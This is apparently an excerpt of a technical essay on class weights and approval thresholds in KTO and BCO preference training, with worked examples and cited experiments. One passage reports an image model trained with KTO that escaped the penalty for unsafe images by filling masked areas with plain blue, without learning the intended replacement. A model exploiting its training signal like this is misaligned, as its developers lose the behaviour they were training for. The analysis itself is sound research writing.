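The correction subtracts 640 acceptable responses from the losers, in the proportions found among the 960 acceptable winners. Two-thirds of those winners are excellent, so it removes 427 excellent responses when the losers contain only 160, and 213 adequate ones when they contain 480. The total removed is right, but 267 adequate answers still count as bad. That is 74% of the corrected bad class, measured against its 360 truly unacceptable responses, while adequate answers are only 33% of the known positives. With equal class weights, the model therefore learns to avoid adequate answers, whereas clean labels would have made them more likely.

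This could be a sensible outcome on prompts where the model can give an excellent answer instead. It is worse on hard prompts, where an adequate answer may be the best the model can do.

Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their theory. It assumes that labeling errors don't depend on the example, but raters probably make more mistakes when two responses are similar. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) proposes a new loss for unlabeled positives that are hard to separate from negatives, and an adequate answer that lost to an excellent one seems to be an example. But a developer can't use a better loss to find out what share of the rejected responses are adequate answers like this.

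Ratings can solve this problem. If raters check 400 randomly chosen losers, they will find about 256 acceptable, and those 256 are a random sample of the acceptable losers. The developer can use them in the subtraction in place of the winners. In the example, about one-quarter of them would be excellent and three-quarters adequate, so the correction would remove the right number of each, apart from sampling error. The developer could also train directly on the 144 or so responses that raters confirmed were unacceptable.

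### Using the wrong contamination rate

The ratings also supply the contamination rate, which the correction needs even when the random-draw assumption holds. The 90%/20% classifier accepts 64.8% of losers, and the correction gives these estimates of how often it accepts unacceptable responses:

| Assumed contamination rate | Estimated acceptance of unacceptable responses |
|---|---|
| 0% (every loser is bad) | 65% |
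| 40% | 48% |
| 64% (correct) | 20% |
| 80% | −36%, clamped to 0% |

If the assumed rate is too low, some acceptable responses remain in the bad class. At 40%, they still make up two-fifths of it, and the model keeps learning to avoid them. If the rate is too high, the loss subtracts more good responses than the rejected set contains. The estimate then reaches zero too early, the clamp switches off the penalty, and the model stops learning to avoid bad answers that it still gives. In this example, that happens at any assumed rate above 72%, so a developer who mistakenly used the true share of 80% as the contamination rate would cause it.

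Kiryo and colleagues tested assumed shares of positives from 20% below the true value to 20% above it. On handwritten digits, the true value worked best, and guessing low hurt more than guessing high. On the other three datasets, a share 10% or 20% too high worked best. They attribute this to the clamp acting more often, which limits overfitting. Positives made up only 40% to 50% of the unlabeled data in those tests, so these results aren't a good reason to guess high with losers. A 20% overestimate would turn 64% into 77%, past the point where the classifier above appears perfect.

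With 400 rated losers, the margin of error on the 64% is about 5 points, so the estimated acceptance of unacceptable responses could be anywhere from 10% to 28%. The estimate becomes less precise as the assistant improves. When 95% of its responses are acceptable, so are 90% of the losers, and the same 400 ratings would give a range of 0% to 36%. At that stage, the developer would probably do better to pay for more ratings and train on the losers that raters reject.

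## Setting class weights and the approval rate they demand

A developer who trains a policy on undesirable labels has to decide how much each one counts, whether it comes from a vote, a lost comparison or a rater. In KTO, two class weights determine this. The usual advice is to choose weights that balance the classes. But the weights also set the approval threshold, the share of desirable labels a kind of response needs to become more likely, and a developer can easily set it to 91% without realizing it.

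### The KTO loss

For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, KTO first computes a margin *m*, which measures how far the response's log ratio lies above or below the reference point *z*:

m = β × (log [policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] − z)

The loss then depends on the label:

loss if desirable = w₊ × [1 − σ(m)]

loss if undesirable = w₋ × σ(m)

The class weights are w₊ and w₋, and σ is the logistic function. Raising *m* lowers the loss on a desirable response and raises it on an undesirable one. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how quickly the loss levels off.

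Ethayarajh and colleagues define the reference point as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. This is the average log ratio over the responses the policy would give to the prompt, so a response counts as a gain only if training has raised its log probability by more than that average. Sampling new responses to compute the average is slow, so they approximate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt and averaging the log ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, they use zero. They avoid the real pairs because people often choose labeled responses for being very good or very bad, which makes their log ratios atypical. Every response in the batch shares the resulting *z*, and training treats it as a constant.

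A label's effect on training depends on its class weight and on the slope of σ, which equals σ(m) × [1 − σ(m)]. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of zero, where every response starts, 0.10 at ±2 and 0.02 at ±4. Once training has moved a response far from the reference point in either direction, its label has little further effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this lets KTO ignore some mislabeled examples, at the risk of also ignoring correct ones that are hard to learn.

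### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that a fraction *s* of the labels on some kind of response are desirable, and that all responses of that kind have the same margin. The average loss per label is

s × w₊ × [1 − σ(m)] + (1 − s) × w₋ × σ(m)

= s × w₊ + [(1 − s) × w₋ − s × w₊] × σ(m)

Training can change only σ(m), so the sign of the bracket decides the direction. If the bracket is negative, raising the margin lowers the loss, and this happens when

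s > w₋ / (w₊ + w₋)

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. It contains only the weights because the slope of σ, which is the same for desirable and undesirable labels at the same margin, cancels. The same bracket appears in an appendix by Ethayarajh and colleagues, who consider two answers to one prompt on which raters disagree. They set the weights equal and prove that a KTO update then makes the answer most raters prefer more likely relative to the other.

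With equal weights, the threshold is 50%, so the loss pushes up both a kind of response with 51% desirable labels and one with 99%. The push on the 51% kind is much weaker, but nothing in the loss stops it after a small increase, as long as the reference point stays fixed. BCO's logistic loss has the same threshold relative to its own reference point, but with that loss the 51% kind would settle at a margin of log(0.51/0.49), or 0.04.

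### Where the formula is only approximate

The derivation assumes that the implied rewards of good and bad examples of one kind move together. As training proceeds, the policy starts to tell them apart, so their slopes differ. Suppose that, after multiplying by β, the implied reward has reached 1 for desirable responses and −1 for undesirable ones, and the reference point has risen to 0.5. The margins are then 0.5 and −1.5, and the slopes are 0.235 and 0.149. Any feature the two groups still share, such as tone or layout, now needs only 39% desirable labels to become more likely, even with equal weights.

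A rising reference point therefore favors the desirable class. This may explain a problem in *Safe at the Margins* (2025), which used KTO to make a model safer in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole. The KL divergence spiked during training, and the paper hypothesizes that this made the model overemphasize desirable examples and underfit undesirable ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses before KTO made training steadier.

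Some versions of KTO also compute the reference point differently. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* uses the average implied reward of the labeled responses in the batch, which takes less compute. With one desirable label to ten undesirable ones, that average is close to the implied reward of the undesirable class. If the implied rewards are again 1 and −1, the undesirable examples sit on a steeper part of the curve than the desirable ones. Weights of 13.33 and 1 then give a threshold of about 13%, compared with 7% at the start of training.

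The probabilities of all responses to a prompt must also sum to 1, so a kind of answer can become rarer even when its approval rate is above the threshold. For example, if two equally common kinds make up nearly all of the model's replies and are labeled desirable 95% and 70% of the time, equal weights push both up. Both can't rise, so the 95% kind, which is pushed harder, becomes more common and the 70% kind becomes rarer. When every kind is below the threshold, probability moves to responses that have no labels, and those may be worse.

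So the formula is most reliable early in training and for comparing weight settings. It still shows the effect of balancing the classes, because that effect is much larger than these corrections.

### Balancing puts the threshold at the average

| Desirable to undesirable labels | Weights, desirable and undesirable | Average share of desirable labels | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% |
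| 1:10 | 1 and 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 1:10 | 13.33 and 1 | 9% | 7% |
| 10:1 | 1 and 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 10:1 | 1 and 10 | 91% | 91% |

The weights of 13.33 and 1 come from an experiment in which Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples. These weights make a kind of response more likely even if only 8% of its labels are desirable. The last row shows the opposite problem, with a kind of response whose labels are 85% desirable. Equal weights make it much more likely, but after balancing, its desirable labels count for 0.85 and its undesirable ones for 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so the model learns to avoid it.

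In general, the odds at the threshold are the odds in the file divided by the weighted ratio:

w₋ / w₊ = (desirable labels / undesirable labels) / weighted ratio

A weighted ratio of exactly 1 sets the threshold at the dataset's average approval rate instead of 50%. The model therefore keeps habits that are usually labeled undesirable if desirable labels are rare, and drops habits that are usually labeled desirable if desirable labels are common.

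Whether that is a mistake depends on who gave the labels and when. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report on training Qwen's coding agents, describes feedback from software engineers at the company. A language model classified 20.0% of their follow-up messages as negative, 3.5% as positive and the rest as neutral. If a developer drops the neutral messages and balances the other two classes, the threshold is 15%, so training would make a habit more common even if it drew five complaints for every approval. Such a habit could still work most of the time, because satisfied engineers usually went straight on to their next request.

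The same thing happens with the help assistant, where the vote rates are known. Its 1,600 thumbs-up and 1,600 thumbs-down are already balanced, so equal weights are consistent with the standard advice. Users vote up 2% of acceptable answers and vote down 8% of unacceptable ones. If 1,000 answers are of a kind that is acceptable 75% of the time, they receive 15 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Only 43% of their labels are desirable, so the model learns to avoid these answers. At these vote rates, 80% of the answers must be acceptable to reach a label threshold of 50%.

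### Working from costs to weights

A developer can instead start from the acceptable share they want to require. For the help assistant, where an unacceptable answer does three times as much harm as withholding an acceptable one, that share is 75%. To put the threshold there, the weights have to undo the vote rates and then apply the costs:

w₊ / w₋ = vote-rate ratio × (benefit of an acceptable answer / harm of an unacceptable one)

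With the current vote-rate ratio of 4, the formula gives a weight ratio of 4 × 1/3, or weights of 4 and 3. It assumes that every vote is correct and that voting depends only on whether the answer is acceptable. If vote rates differ by topic, one pair of weights can't set the right threshold for every topic.

The class ratio doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the assistant improves until 95% of its responses are acceptable, and users vote as before. The log then has 1,900 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down. A developer who rebalances the classes sets weights of 1 and 4.75, which raises the required share of acceptable answers from 80% to 95%. Training then makes an answer style that is acceptable 90% of the time less likely, even though the developer would be glad to keep it. The cost-based weights stay at 4 and 3 because neither the users' voting habits nor the costs have changed.

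The calculation applies a result from Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which proves that moving a classifier's threshold from 50% to *p* requires multiplying the number or weight of negative examples by p/(1 − p). For a threshold of 75%, the factor is 3. Tripling the undesirable weight in KTO likewise moves its threshold from 50% to 75%.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from shifting baselines, using a well-known credit dataset as the example. Its cost table assigns a cost of 0 to refusing a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. The help assistant's developer could make a similar mistake. If giving no answer counts as 0, an acceptable answer as 1 and an unacceptable one as −3, the threshold is 75%. If the developer also subtracts 1 for withholding an acceptable answer, that loss is counted twice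 and the threshold falls to 60%.

For the learning methods of the time, Elkan advised leaving the training data unchanged and then applying the cut-off to the classifier's estimated probabilities. A policy trained with KTO produces an answer without such an estimate. It learns its threshold during training, so changing how much each type of error counts requires retraining. Products that can withhold an answer, such as code editors, have another option.

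### Thresholds in code completion

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, once used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter was a small model that scored each situation using 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, the filter followed Elkan's recipe, and GitHub could have moved the cut-off without retraining the model that wrote the code.

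Cursor built the threshold into its Tab model rather than a filter with a few features, because the model already had a much richer representation of the code. The example rewards of 0.75, −0.25 and 0 give the same 25% threshold as class weights of 3 and 1. The actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the file and suggest more.

The threshold is easier to interpret here than in KTO for two reasons. Every suggestion shown is either accepted or rejected, so there is no vote-rate ratio to correct, and 25% of labels means 25% of suggestions. And when training makes a suggestion less likely, the model can show nothing instead, which the company has assigned a value of zero. But the method needs data from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users and wait 1.5 to 2 hours for the next round of labels.

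The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the reduction was in suggestions that users rejected. A well-placed threshold should produce this result, but the published figures don't separate the threshold's effect from other improvements in the new model.

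GitHub reports a similar trade for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature much like Tab. Some developers had complained that it interrupted them too often, so GitHub tuned the suggestion threshold and added training examples where the right action was no edit. In tests against the version then in use, the May release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions with a 23.2% higher acceptance rate, and the November release showed 24.5% fewer with a 26.5% higher rate. If the acceptance rate is per suggestion shown, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before with the May release and 4% to 5% fewer with the November release. Other developers wanted more suggestions, and GitHub concluded that no single setting suits everyone.

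Label counts alone can be a misleading guide to how cautious a model will be. GitHub trained its first attempt on finished code changes, which contain almost no cases where the right action is to leave the code alone. The model often did nothing, although such data would be expected to make it overeager. GitHub attributes this to the lack of training data on the unfinished edits that developers make along the way.

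### Where the recommended ratio comes from

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a weighted ratio between 1 and 1.5. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, gives a slightly narrower range of 1:1 to 4:3 and recommends raising the weight of the rarer class. The range is the same in the newest version of the page and one from 2025. Both weights default to 1. With ten desirable labels for each undesirable one, the defaults give an approval threshold of 50%, while following the advice raises it to between 88% and 91%.

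The range is based on experiments rather than a derivation. On imbalanced samples from three preference datasets, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a weighted ratio of 4:3 worked best, whichever class was smaller. On UltraFeedback, 1:1 worked best. They also varied the desirable weight on the full UltraFeedback data, where splitting the pairs gives classes of equal size. The scores below are for the Zephyr model on GSM8K (grade-school math), BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and HumanEval (programming), with the undesirable weight fixed at 1.

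| Desirable weight | Approval threshold | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 57% | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 50% | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 43% | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 33% | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Before KTO | | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 |

Equal weights did best on math and reasoning. A desirable weight of 1.33, though well inside the recommended range, lowered the BBH score by 7 points, to slightly below its level before KTO. On HumanEval, that weight did best of the five and equal weights came fourth. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. If so, the middle three settings are indistinguishable on math, and the table mainly shows that large departures from balance hurt performance.

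The best weights also depend on the rest of the loss. A version of KTO that saves memory by omitting the reference model used a desirable weight of 1.75. Changing that weight to 1.5 or 2 lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH by several points. A developer who changes the loss should test the weights again.

All of these datasets consist of split comparisons, so the share of desirable labels is a win rate. The help assistant's answers that open with a clarifying question win only 47.5% of their comparisons, so equal weights make them less likely. Weights of 4 for desirable and 3 for undesirable labels lower the threshold to 43% and make them more likely. This may be one reason a ratio slightly above 1 sometimes helps with comparisons, since many of the losing answers are acceptable. The experiments didn't test that explanation, and they don't show that the same ratio suits votes, where the share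 of desirable labels depends on who votes.

### Does the rule carry over to safety data?

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a ratio above 1 helps because most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they penalize bad ones. On GSM8K, for instance, a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one. They say a weighted ratio below 1 may work better for tasks such as preventing toxicity, but they don't report an experiment on this or suggest how far below 1 to go.

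The benchmark rule is a poor fit for safety data because its threshold depends on how the developer collected the prompts. In a sample of ordinary traffic, perhaps 98% of responses are harmless, and a weighted ratio between 1 and 1.5 gives a threshold of 97% to 98%. If the developer instead collects prompts written to provoke the model, and half of the responses are harmful, the same rule gives a threshold of 40% to 50%. Training would then make a kind of response more likely even if it was harmful 45% of the time. The harm to a user is the same in both cases, so the developer has no reason to want such different thresholds.

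Evidence from safety training is thin, but it suggests modest changes in weight can have large effects. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tried to stop a model from refusing harmless requests by reducing the weight of the harmful examples in its training data. Halving that weight made the model more compliant on most tests of over-refusal, but its scores on two safety tests fell from 0.96 to 0.86 and from 0.98 to 0.88. If those scores are the share of safe responses, unsafe ones more than tripled on the first test and rose almost sixfold on the second. Another method in the same paper, which changes the direction of the harmful examples' gradient as well as its size, reduced refusals about as much and kept the scores at 0.95 and 0.98.

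That experiment used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates every example and a lower weight only makes it imitate less. KTO's undesirable weight controls how strongly training pushes the model away from a response, so a weight that works in one kind of training is weak evidence of what will work in the other. *The Verification Horizon* shows how unpredictable the effect of a weight can be in imitation training. Reducing the weight on responses that drew complaints from 1 to 0.8 raised the average score on three bug-fixing benchmarks from 41.8% to 44.4%, but reducing it to 0.5 lowered the score to 35.1%. A version of KTO trained on the same feedback beat both kinds of imitation on all five benchmarks in the study.

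*GuardPaint* (2026) did apply KTO to safety data, although for images. The system repaints unsafe parts of a picture. Its developers set weights of 1 for safe images, 5 for nudity and 12 for violence, because letting an unsafe image through is far worse than covering up a harmless one. By the formula above, a visual feature that appears in both safe and violent images must come from safe ones more than 92% of the time before training favors it. However, the first KTO model learned to avoid the penalty for unsafe images by filling the masked area with plain blue, without learning what should replace the unsafe content.

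In other early runs, KTO scored safe and unsafe images almost identically. The difference was about a tenth the size of the random noise in the measurement, and a class weight multiplies both. The developers moved to BCO, partly because KTO's weights "scale the loss magnitude but not the gradient shape". BCO's loss treats the two classes just as symmetrically, so the switch didn't remove the need for unequal weights. However, BCO's gradient stays large on examples that the model gets badly wrong, where KTO's shrinks. *GuardPaint* also changed how it measured the reward and added other penalties, so its results can't show which weights would have worked in KTO.

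Without a tested rule, a developer can still calculate the approval threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If one harmful response is as bad as losing 50 good ones, and every response gets a label, desirable responses should have a weight of 1 and undesirable responses a weight of 50, which sets the threshold at 98%. But the weight of 50 also applies to harmless responses labeled undesirable by mistake. Suppose an automatic classifier wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers about kitchen knives. Only 97% of those answers are then labeled desirable, so the model learns to avoid the topic. The developer has to bring the false flags on harmless topics below 2%, or accept a lower threshold and catch more of the harmful responses some other way.

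## When good and bad labels come from different prompts

A class weight applies equally to every prompt, but a model's failures usually cluster on certain kinds of prompt. Suppose the model that Jung and colleagues imagined, which writes well and codes badly, answers 1,000 writing requests and 1,000 coding requests, and every response gets a correct label. Those of its programs that check their inputs for errors work more often than the rest.

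| | Desirable | Undesirable | Share desirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Code that checks its inputs | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Other code | 40 | 720 | 5% |

The classes are balanced, so the standard advice is to use equal weights and an approval threshold of 50%. Both kinds of code are approved far less often than that. Training therefore makes both less likely, although the developer would want the model to check inputs more often.

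### How BCO relates to training on pairs

Write *r* for a response's implied reward and δ for the reference point. BCO's loss is

loss if desirable = −log σ(r − δ)

loss if undesirable = −log σ(δ − r)

This is the ordinary loss for a two-class classifier, with *r* − δ as the log-odds that the response is desirable. Jung and colleagues prove that it is also an upper bound on the DPO loss. For a winner with implied reward *r*₁ and a loser with *r*₂,

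DPO loss = log[1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)]

sum of the two BCO losses = log[1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂) + e^−(r₁ − δ) + e^−(δ − r₂)]

The sum has two extra positive terms, so it is always larger than the DPO loss, and bringing it close to zero brings the DPO loss there too. The reference point δ cancels out of the DPO loss but affects the gap between the two, which is smallest when δ is midway between the implied rewards. If these rewards are −1 and −3, the DPO loss is 0.13, while the BCO losses add up to 1.36 with δ at zero and 0.63 with δ at −2.

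Single-label data has no pairs, so BCO sets δ midway between the average implied rewards of the desirable and undesirable examples. Jung and colleagues call δ the reward shift and smooth it with a moving average over training steps.

Averaged over responses from the reference model, the implied reward starts at zero and becomes negative as the policy moves away from that model. KTO replaces negative values of its reference point with zero, so the reference point can't match this decline. When Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO on Capybara, a set of preference pairs, the reference point dropped to zero early and stayed there. In their experiments, KTO and BCO without the shift kept the policy close to the reference model, while full BCO moved it about as far as DPO did. BCO's win rates on Capybara and UltraFeedback were mostly similar to DPO's, and KTO's were generally lower.

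Those datasets have a winner and a loser for every prompt. The algebra also holds when the winner and loser come from different prompts, but then the bound applies to a much less useful comparison. If desirable and undesirable examples from the table above were paired at random, 81% of the pairs would contain a good piece of writing and a bad program, and only 9% would contain a good program and a bad program.

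### Three factors in one score

If training could set each score freely, BCO's loss would be lowest where *r* − δ equals the log of the ratio of desirable to undesirable labels for that response, after weighting. Bayes' rule splits this ratio into three factors:

r − δ = log(class factor × prompt factor × response factor)

class factor = (desirable labels × w₊) / (undesirable labels × w₋)

prompt factor = P(prompt | desirable) / P(prompt | undesirable)

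response factor = P(response | prompt, desirable) / P(response | prompt, undesirable)

In the example, the class factor is 1. The prompt factor for coding requests is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Input checks appear in 60% of desirable programs and 20% of undesirable ones, so the response factor for code with checks is 3. The three factors multiply to 1/3, which puts the target for this code 1.1 below the reference point. Code without input checks has a response factor of 1/2, so its target is 2.9 below the reference point.

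Only the response factor carries information about which code is better. The class factor is the same for every example, so a reference point that training could adjust freely would absorb it. The prompt factor differs between writing and coding, so no single reference point can absorb both values.

The policy can't fully absorb the prompt factor either, because the probabilities of all possible responses to a coding request must sum to 1, so they can't all fall. It can only lower the probability of the kinds of response that appear in the data and raise that of others, such as refusing, describing the program in words, or writing code in an unlabeled style. A model can therefore learn to avoid writing code rather than to avoid errors in it.

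### Matching the prompts

The 2024 preprint by Jung and colleagues removes the prompt factor by multiplying the loss on each undesirable example by it. Undesirable code then counts for 1/9 and undesirable writing for 9:

| | Desirable | Undesirable, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 900 | 900 |
| Code that checks its inputs | 60 | 20 |
| Other code | 40 | 80 |

Training now makes code with input checks more likely and code without them less likely. The bound on the DPO loss also applies to the right comparison, between good and bad answers to the same kind of prompt.

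The same weighting helps when the mismatch comes from voting habits. For example, the help assistant's answers to account and technical questions were equally good but drew opposite ratios of votes. Matching balances each topic separately. It doesn't correct differences in voting between long and short answers to the same prompt, because those belong to the response factor.

Matching also gives each kind of prompt its own approval threshold, equal to the average approval rate for that kind, which is 10% for code and 90% for writing. A coding habit that users approve 15% of the time becomes more common, and a writing habit that they approve 85% of the time becomes rarer. As with split comparisons, this is reasonable if the model has to answer every request. If the model could decline instead, the developer might want a threshold based on how much a bad answer harms and a good one helps, and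 matching overrides it.

Coding's share of the total weight also falls from a half to a tenth, so the model learns most about the task it already does well. Multiplying the desirable examples by the inverse ratio instead would remove the prompt factor equally well. The weighted counts would then be 900 to 900 for code and 100 to 100 for writing, which would probably suit a developer who wants better code.

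Either way, a small share of the examples carries most of the weight. With the original weighting, the 100 undesirable writing examples account for 900 of the undesirable class's total weight of 1,000. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted examples give about as precise an average as 123 unweighted ones. A mislabeled writing example also has nine times as much effect as before.

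### Estimating the prompt factor

In a real log, most prompts appear once, with one label, so the developer can't count desirable and undesirable labels for each prompt. Jung and colleagues instead use a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a prompt's meaning and is similar for similar prompts. They train logistic regressions, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the embedding whether a prompt comes from the desirable or the undesirable set. If the training sample contains equal numbers of each, the predicted odds estimate the prompt factor. A coding request with a 10% chance of coming from the desirable set gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Jung and colleagues combine several regressions in an ensemble, which should make the estimates less noisy than a single regression's.

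The estimate can be too coarse. Suppose the coding requests cover two languages, with 90 desirable and 310 undesirable labels for Python and 10 and 590 for Haskell. If the classifier can tell code from prose but not Python from Haskell, every undesirable coding label gets a weight of 1/9. The weighted counts of desirable to undesirable labels are then 90 to 34 for Python and 10 to 66 for Haskell, so the model learns to repeat its usual Python answers and avoid its usual Haskell answers, regardless of their quality.

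The classifier can also draw distinctions that are too fine. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* documentation gives a default of 1,024 prompts for training it. Embeddings often contain more than 700 numbers, which is enough for a logistic regression to separate that many prompts almost perfectly, even if the labels were random. Without a penalty on large coefficients, the classifier would then assign extreme odds to prompts that differ in no useful way. The developer can check for this by testing it on prompts it hasn't seen.

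Extreme weights are a problem even when they are correct, since one example with a weight of 100 can dominate a training step. Hugging Face limits the ratio to between 0.5 and 10 by default. The lower limit matters in the very case that motivates the method. Undesirable code should have a weight of 0.11, but the limit raises it to 0.5:

| | Desirable | Undesirable, exact weight | Undesirable, default limits |
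|---|---|---|---|
| Code that checks its inputs | 60 | 20 | 90 |
| Other code | 40 | 80 | 360 |

With the default limits, code with input checks still has more undesirable weight than desirable weight, so training makes the model less likely to write it. A developer with a mismatch this large should lower the minimum weight, which matters less for stability than the maximum because very small weights can't dominate a training step. Prompt matching is off by default, and developers must supply an embedding function to use it.

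### One desirable label for every ten undesirable ones

The preprint's derivation assumes equal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels. With unequal classes, the result depends on how the training code averages the loss. BCO's formula averages the loss over each class separately and adds the two averages, so the class factor is 1 whatever the class sizes. Code that pools all the examples into one average gives each example the same weight. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, the class factor is then 1/10 and every target falls by 2.3.

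The odds from the prompt classifier also depend on the class ratio. If the developer trains it on the full 1:10 file instead of equal samples, its odds are one-tenth of the prompt factor. Each combination leaves a different class factor:

| How the loss averages | Classifier trained on equal samples | Classifier trained on the 1:10 file |
|---|---|---|
| Within each class | 1 | 10 |
| Over all examples | 1/10 | 1 |

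Two of these choices remove the class imbalance, one leaves it unchanged, and one reverses it. All four are the same when the classes are equal in size. But a class factor of 1 isn't automatically right, because it puts the threshold at the average approval rate, which is 9% here.

An earlier version of Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* page describes a loss function that returns one loss per example, which suggests that the trainer pools the losses from both classes. Jung and colleagues' code probably did too, because in one experiment they duplicated desirable examples to balance the classes and said that training could otherwise become unstable. If their code had averaged within each class, duplicating a whole class should have made no difference, since its average would stay the same. The current trainer's settings include no class weights like KTO's, so a developer who wants to correct the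 ratio has to duplicate examples or modify the loss.

The same edition says that the reference point is a moving average of all implied rewards. This equals BCO's midpoint when the classes are equal, but at 1:10 it lies close to the undesirable class. Suppose the implied rewards are −1 for desirable examples and −3 for undesirable ones, and the loss pools all examples. For features that both classes share, such as being code, the reference point determines how the downward push from undesirable labels compares with the upward push from desirable ones:

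| Reference point | Value | Downward push for each unit of upward push |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the class averages | −2.0 | 10 |
| Average of all implied rewards | −2.8 | 33 |
| Fixed at zero | 0 | 0.65 |
| Learned along with the policy | −0.35 | 1 |

Setting the reference point at the midpoint leaves the 10-to-1 imbalance unchanged. Setting it at the average of all rewards more than triples the imbalance, because the desirable examples are then far above the reference point and BCO pushes them up only weakly. A learned reference point instead rises from the midpoint until the upward and downward pushes cancel. The midpoint and the overall average both fall with the implied rewards, so the downward pressure doesn't ease as the shared features become less likely.

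Small batches add noise. The trainer's default is eight examples per device, and with one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, about 47% of such batches contain no desirable example. The desirable class's average then has to come from earlier batches, which is one reason C-BPO keeps separate running averages for the two classes.

### What the experiments tested

The 2024 preprint tested mismatch by varying the share of prompts that had both a desirable and an undesirable response. When only 25% did, KTO and BCO without prompt matching both scored below the starting model on one task. The theory predicts this kind of failure, because making a policy's usual answers to some prompts less likely doesn't guarantee that better answers will replace them.

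The preprint also reports results for BCO's two techniques, the reward shift and prompt matching, separately and together. The model won 12.18% of comparisons with neither technique, 13.75% or 14.84% with one, depending on which, and 16.16% with both. These gains are modest. On a test of 1,000 prompts, a win rate of 15% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so only the difference between using neither technique and using both would be clear.

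The benefit of the ensemble is less certain because the preprint gives two sets of figures. In its table, the win rate rises from 14.60% with a single regression to 16.16% with the ensemble, but in its text, it rises from 21.59% to 25.09%. The table's figure for the ensemble matches the result for the full method, so the table is probably right and the gain is about 1.6 percentage points.

The version that Jung and colleagues published at a conference in 2025 leaves out prompt matching, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy. It keeps the loss, the bound and the reward shift, but replaces the mismatch experiments with a test on HelpSteer2. Only responses with the top helpfulness score were labeled desirable, and these made up 38.65% of the data. BCO beat KTO and DPO on all four models trained. In a separate comparison on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct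 scored 26.9% before training, 27.8% after KTO, 29.5% after DPO and 31.4% after BCO, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

The comparison with KTO may be unfair. The researchers report setting KTO's weight on undesirable examples to 1.58 to balance the classes, but the undesirable class was already larger. If they trained with that weight, the weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable examples was 1:2.5 and KTO's approval threshold was 61%. Putting the 1.58 on desirable examples would have balanced the classes and set the threshold at 39%. This may only be a mistake in the write-up, since they balanced the classes correctly for BCO.

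Later comparisons provide little evidence on prompt matching either. Ma and colleagues found that BCO outperformed KTO across five writing tasks, but they define BCO only by its loss and reward shift. A developer who uses matching is therefore relying mostly on the derivation and one preprint.

### Prompts with only bad labels

HelpSteer2 also has a milder prompt mismatch than a typical log of votes. Each prompt has two responses, and the researchers dropped pairs with equal scores, so at most one response in each pair could be desirable. Going by their totals, about 5,580 of the 7,221 pairs have one response of each kind. The other roughly 1,640 pairs (23%) have two undesirable responses, which make up 37% of all undesirable labels.

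No weighting can make those prompts informative on their own. Their prompt factor is zero, so exact matching gives their labels a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from them. With a minimum weight of 0.5, the model learns to avoid the answers it gave, but the response factor compares good answers with bad ones, and the data contains no good answers to these prompts.

When a prompt has only bad answers, the developer can use an embedding to look for good answers to similar prompts. A failed attempt to sort a list in Python can be compared with successful ones. But if the model has never written a working Haskell program, the nearest successes may be in Python, and the comparison would again teach it to avoid Haskell. The developer then needs at least some acceptable Haskell programs, whether from a programmer, a stronger model or many more attempts by the same model.

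Prompts with only good labels have the opposite problem, because they have no undesirable examples for matching to multiply. Nothing offsets the push toward the answers in the data. This does less harm if the labels are right, because the model learns to repeat acceptable answers.

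## Reweighting, resampling or discarding examples

Suppose a developer has 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and decides, based on how harmful each kind of error is, that the two classes should have equal total weight. They could multiply the loss on each desirable example by 10, include each desirable example ten times, drop 9,000 undesirable examples, or collect 9,000 more desirable ones. In theory, the first two options set the same approval threshold and use the same data, but they can train different models. The other two also change the amount of training data.

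### How much information is left

A weighted dataset carries less information than its size suggests, because a few examples dominate every average. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which Leslie Kish proposed in 1965:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

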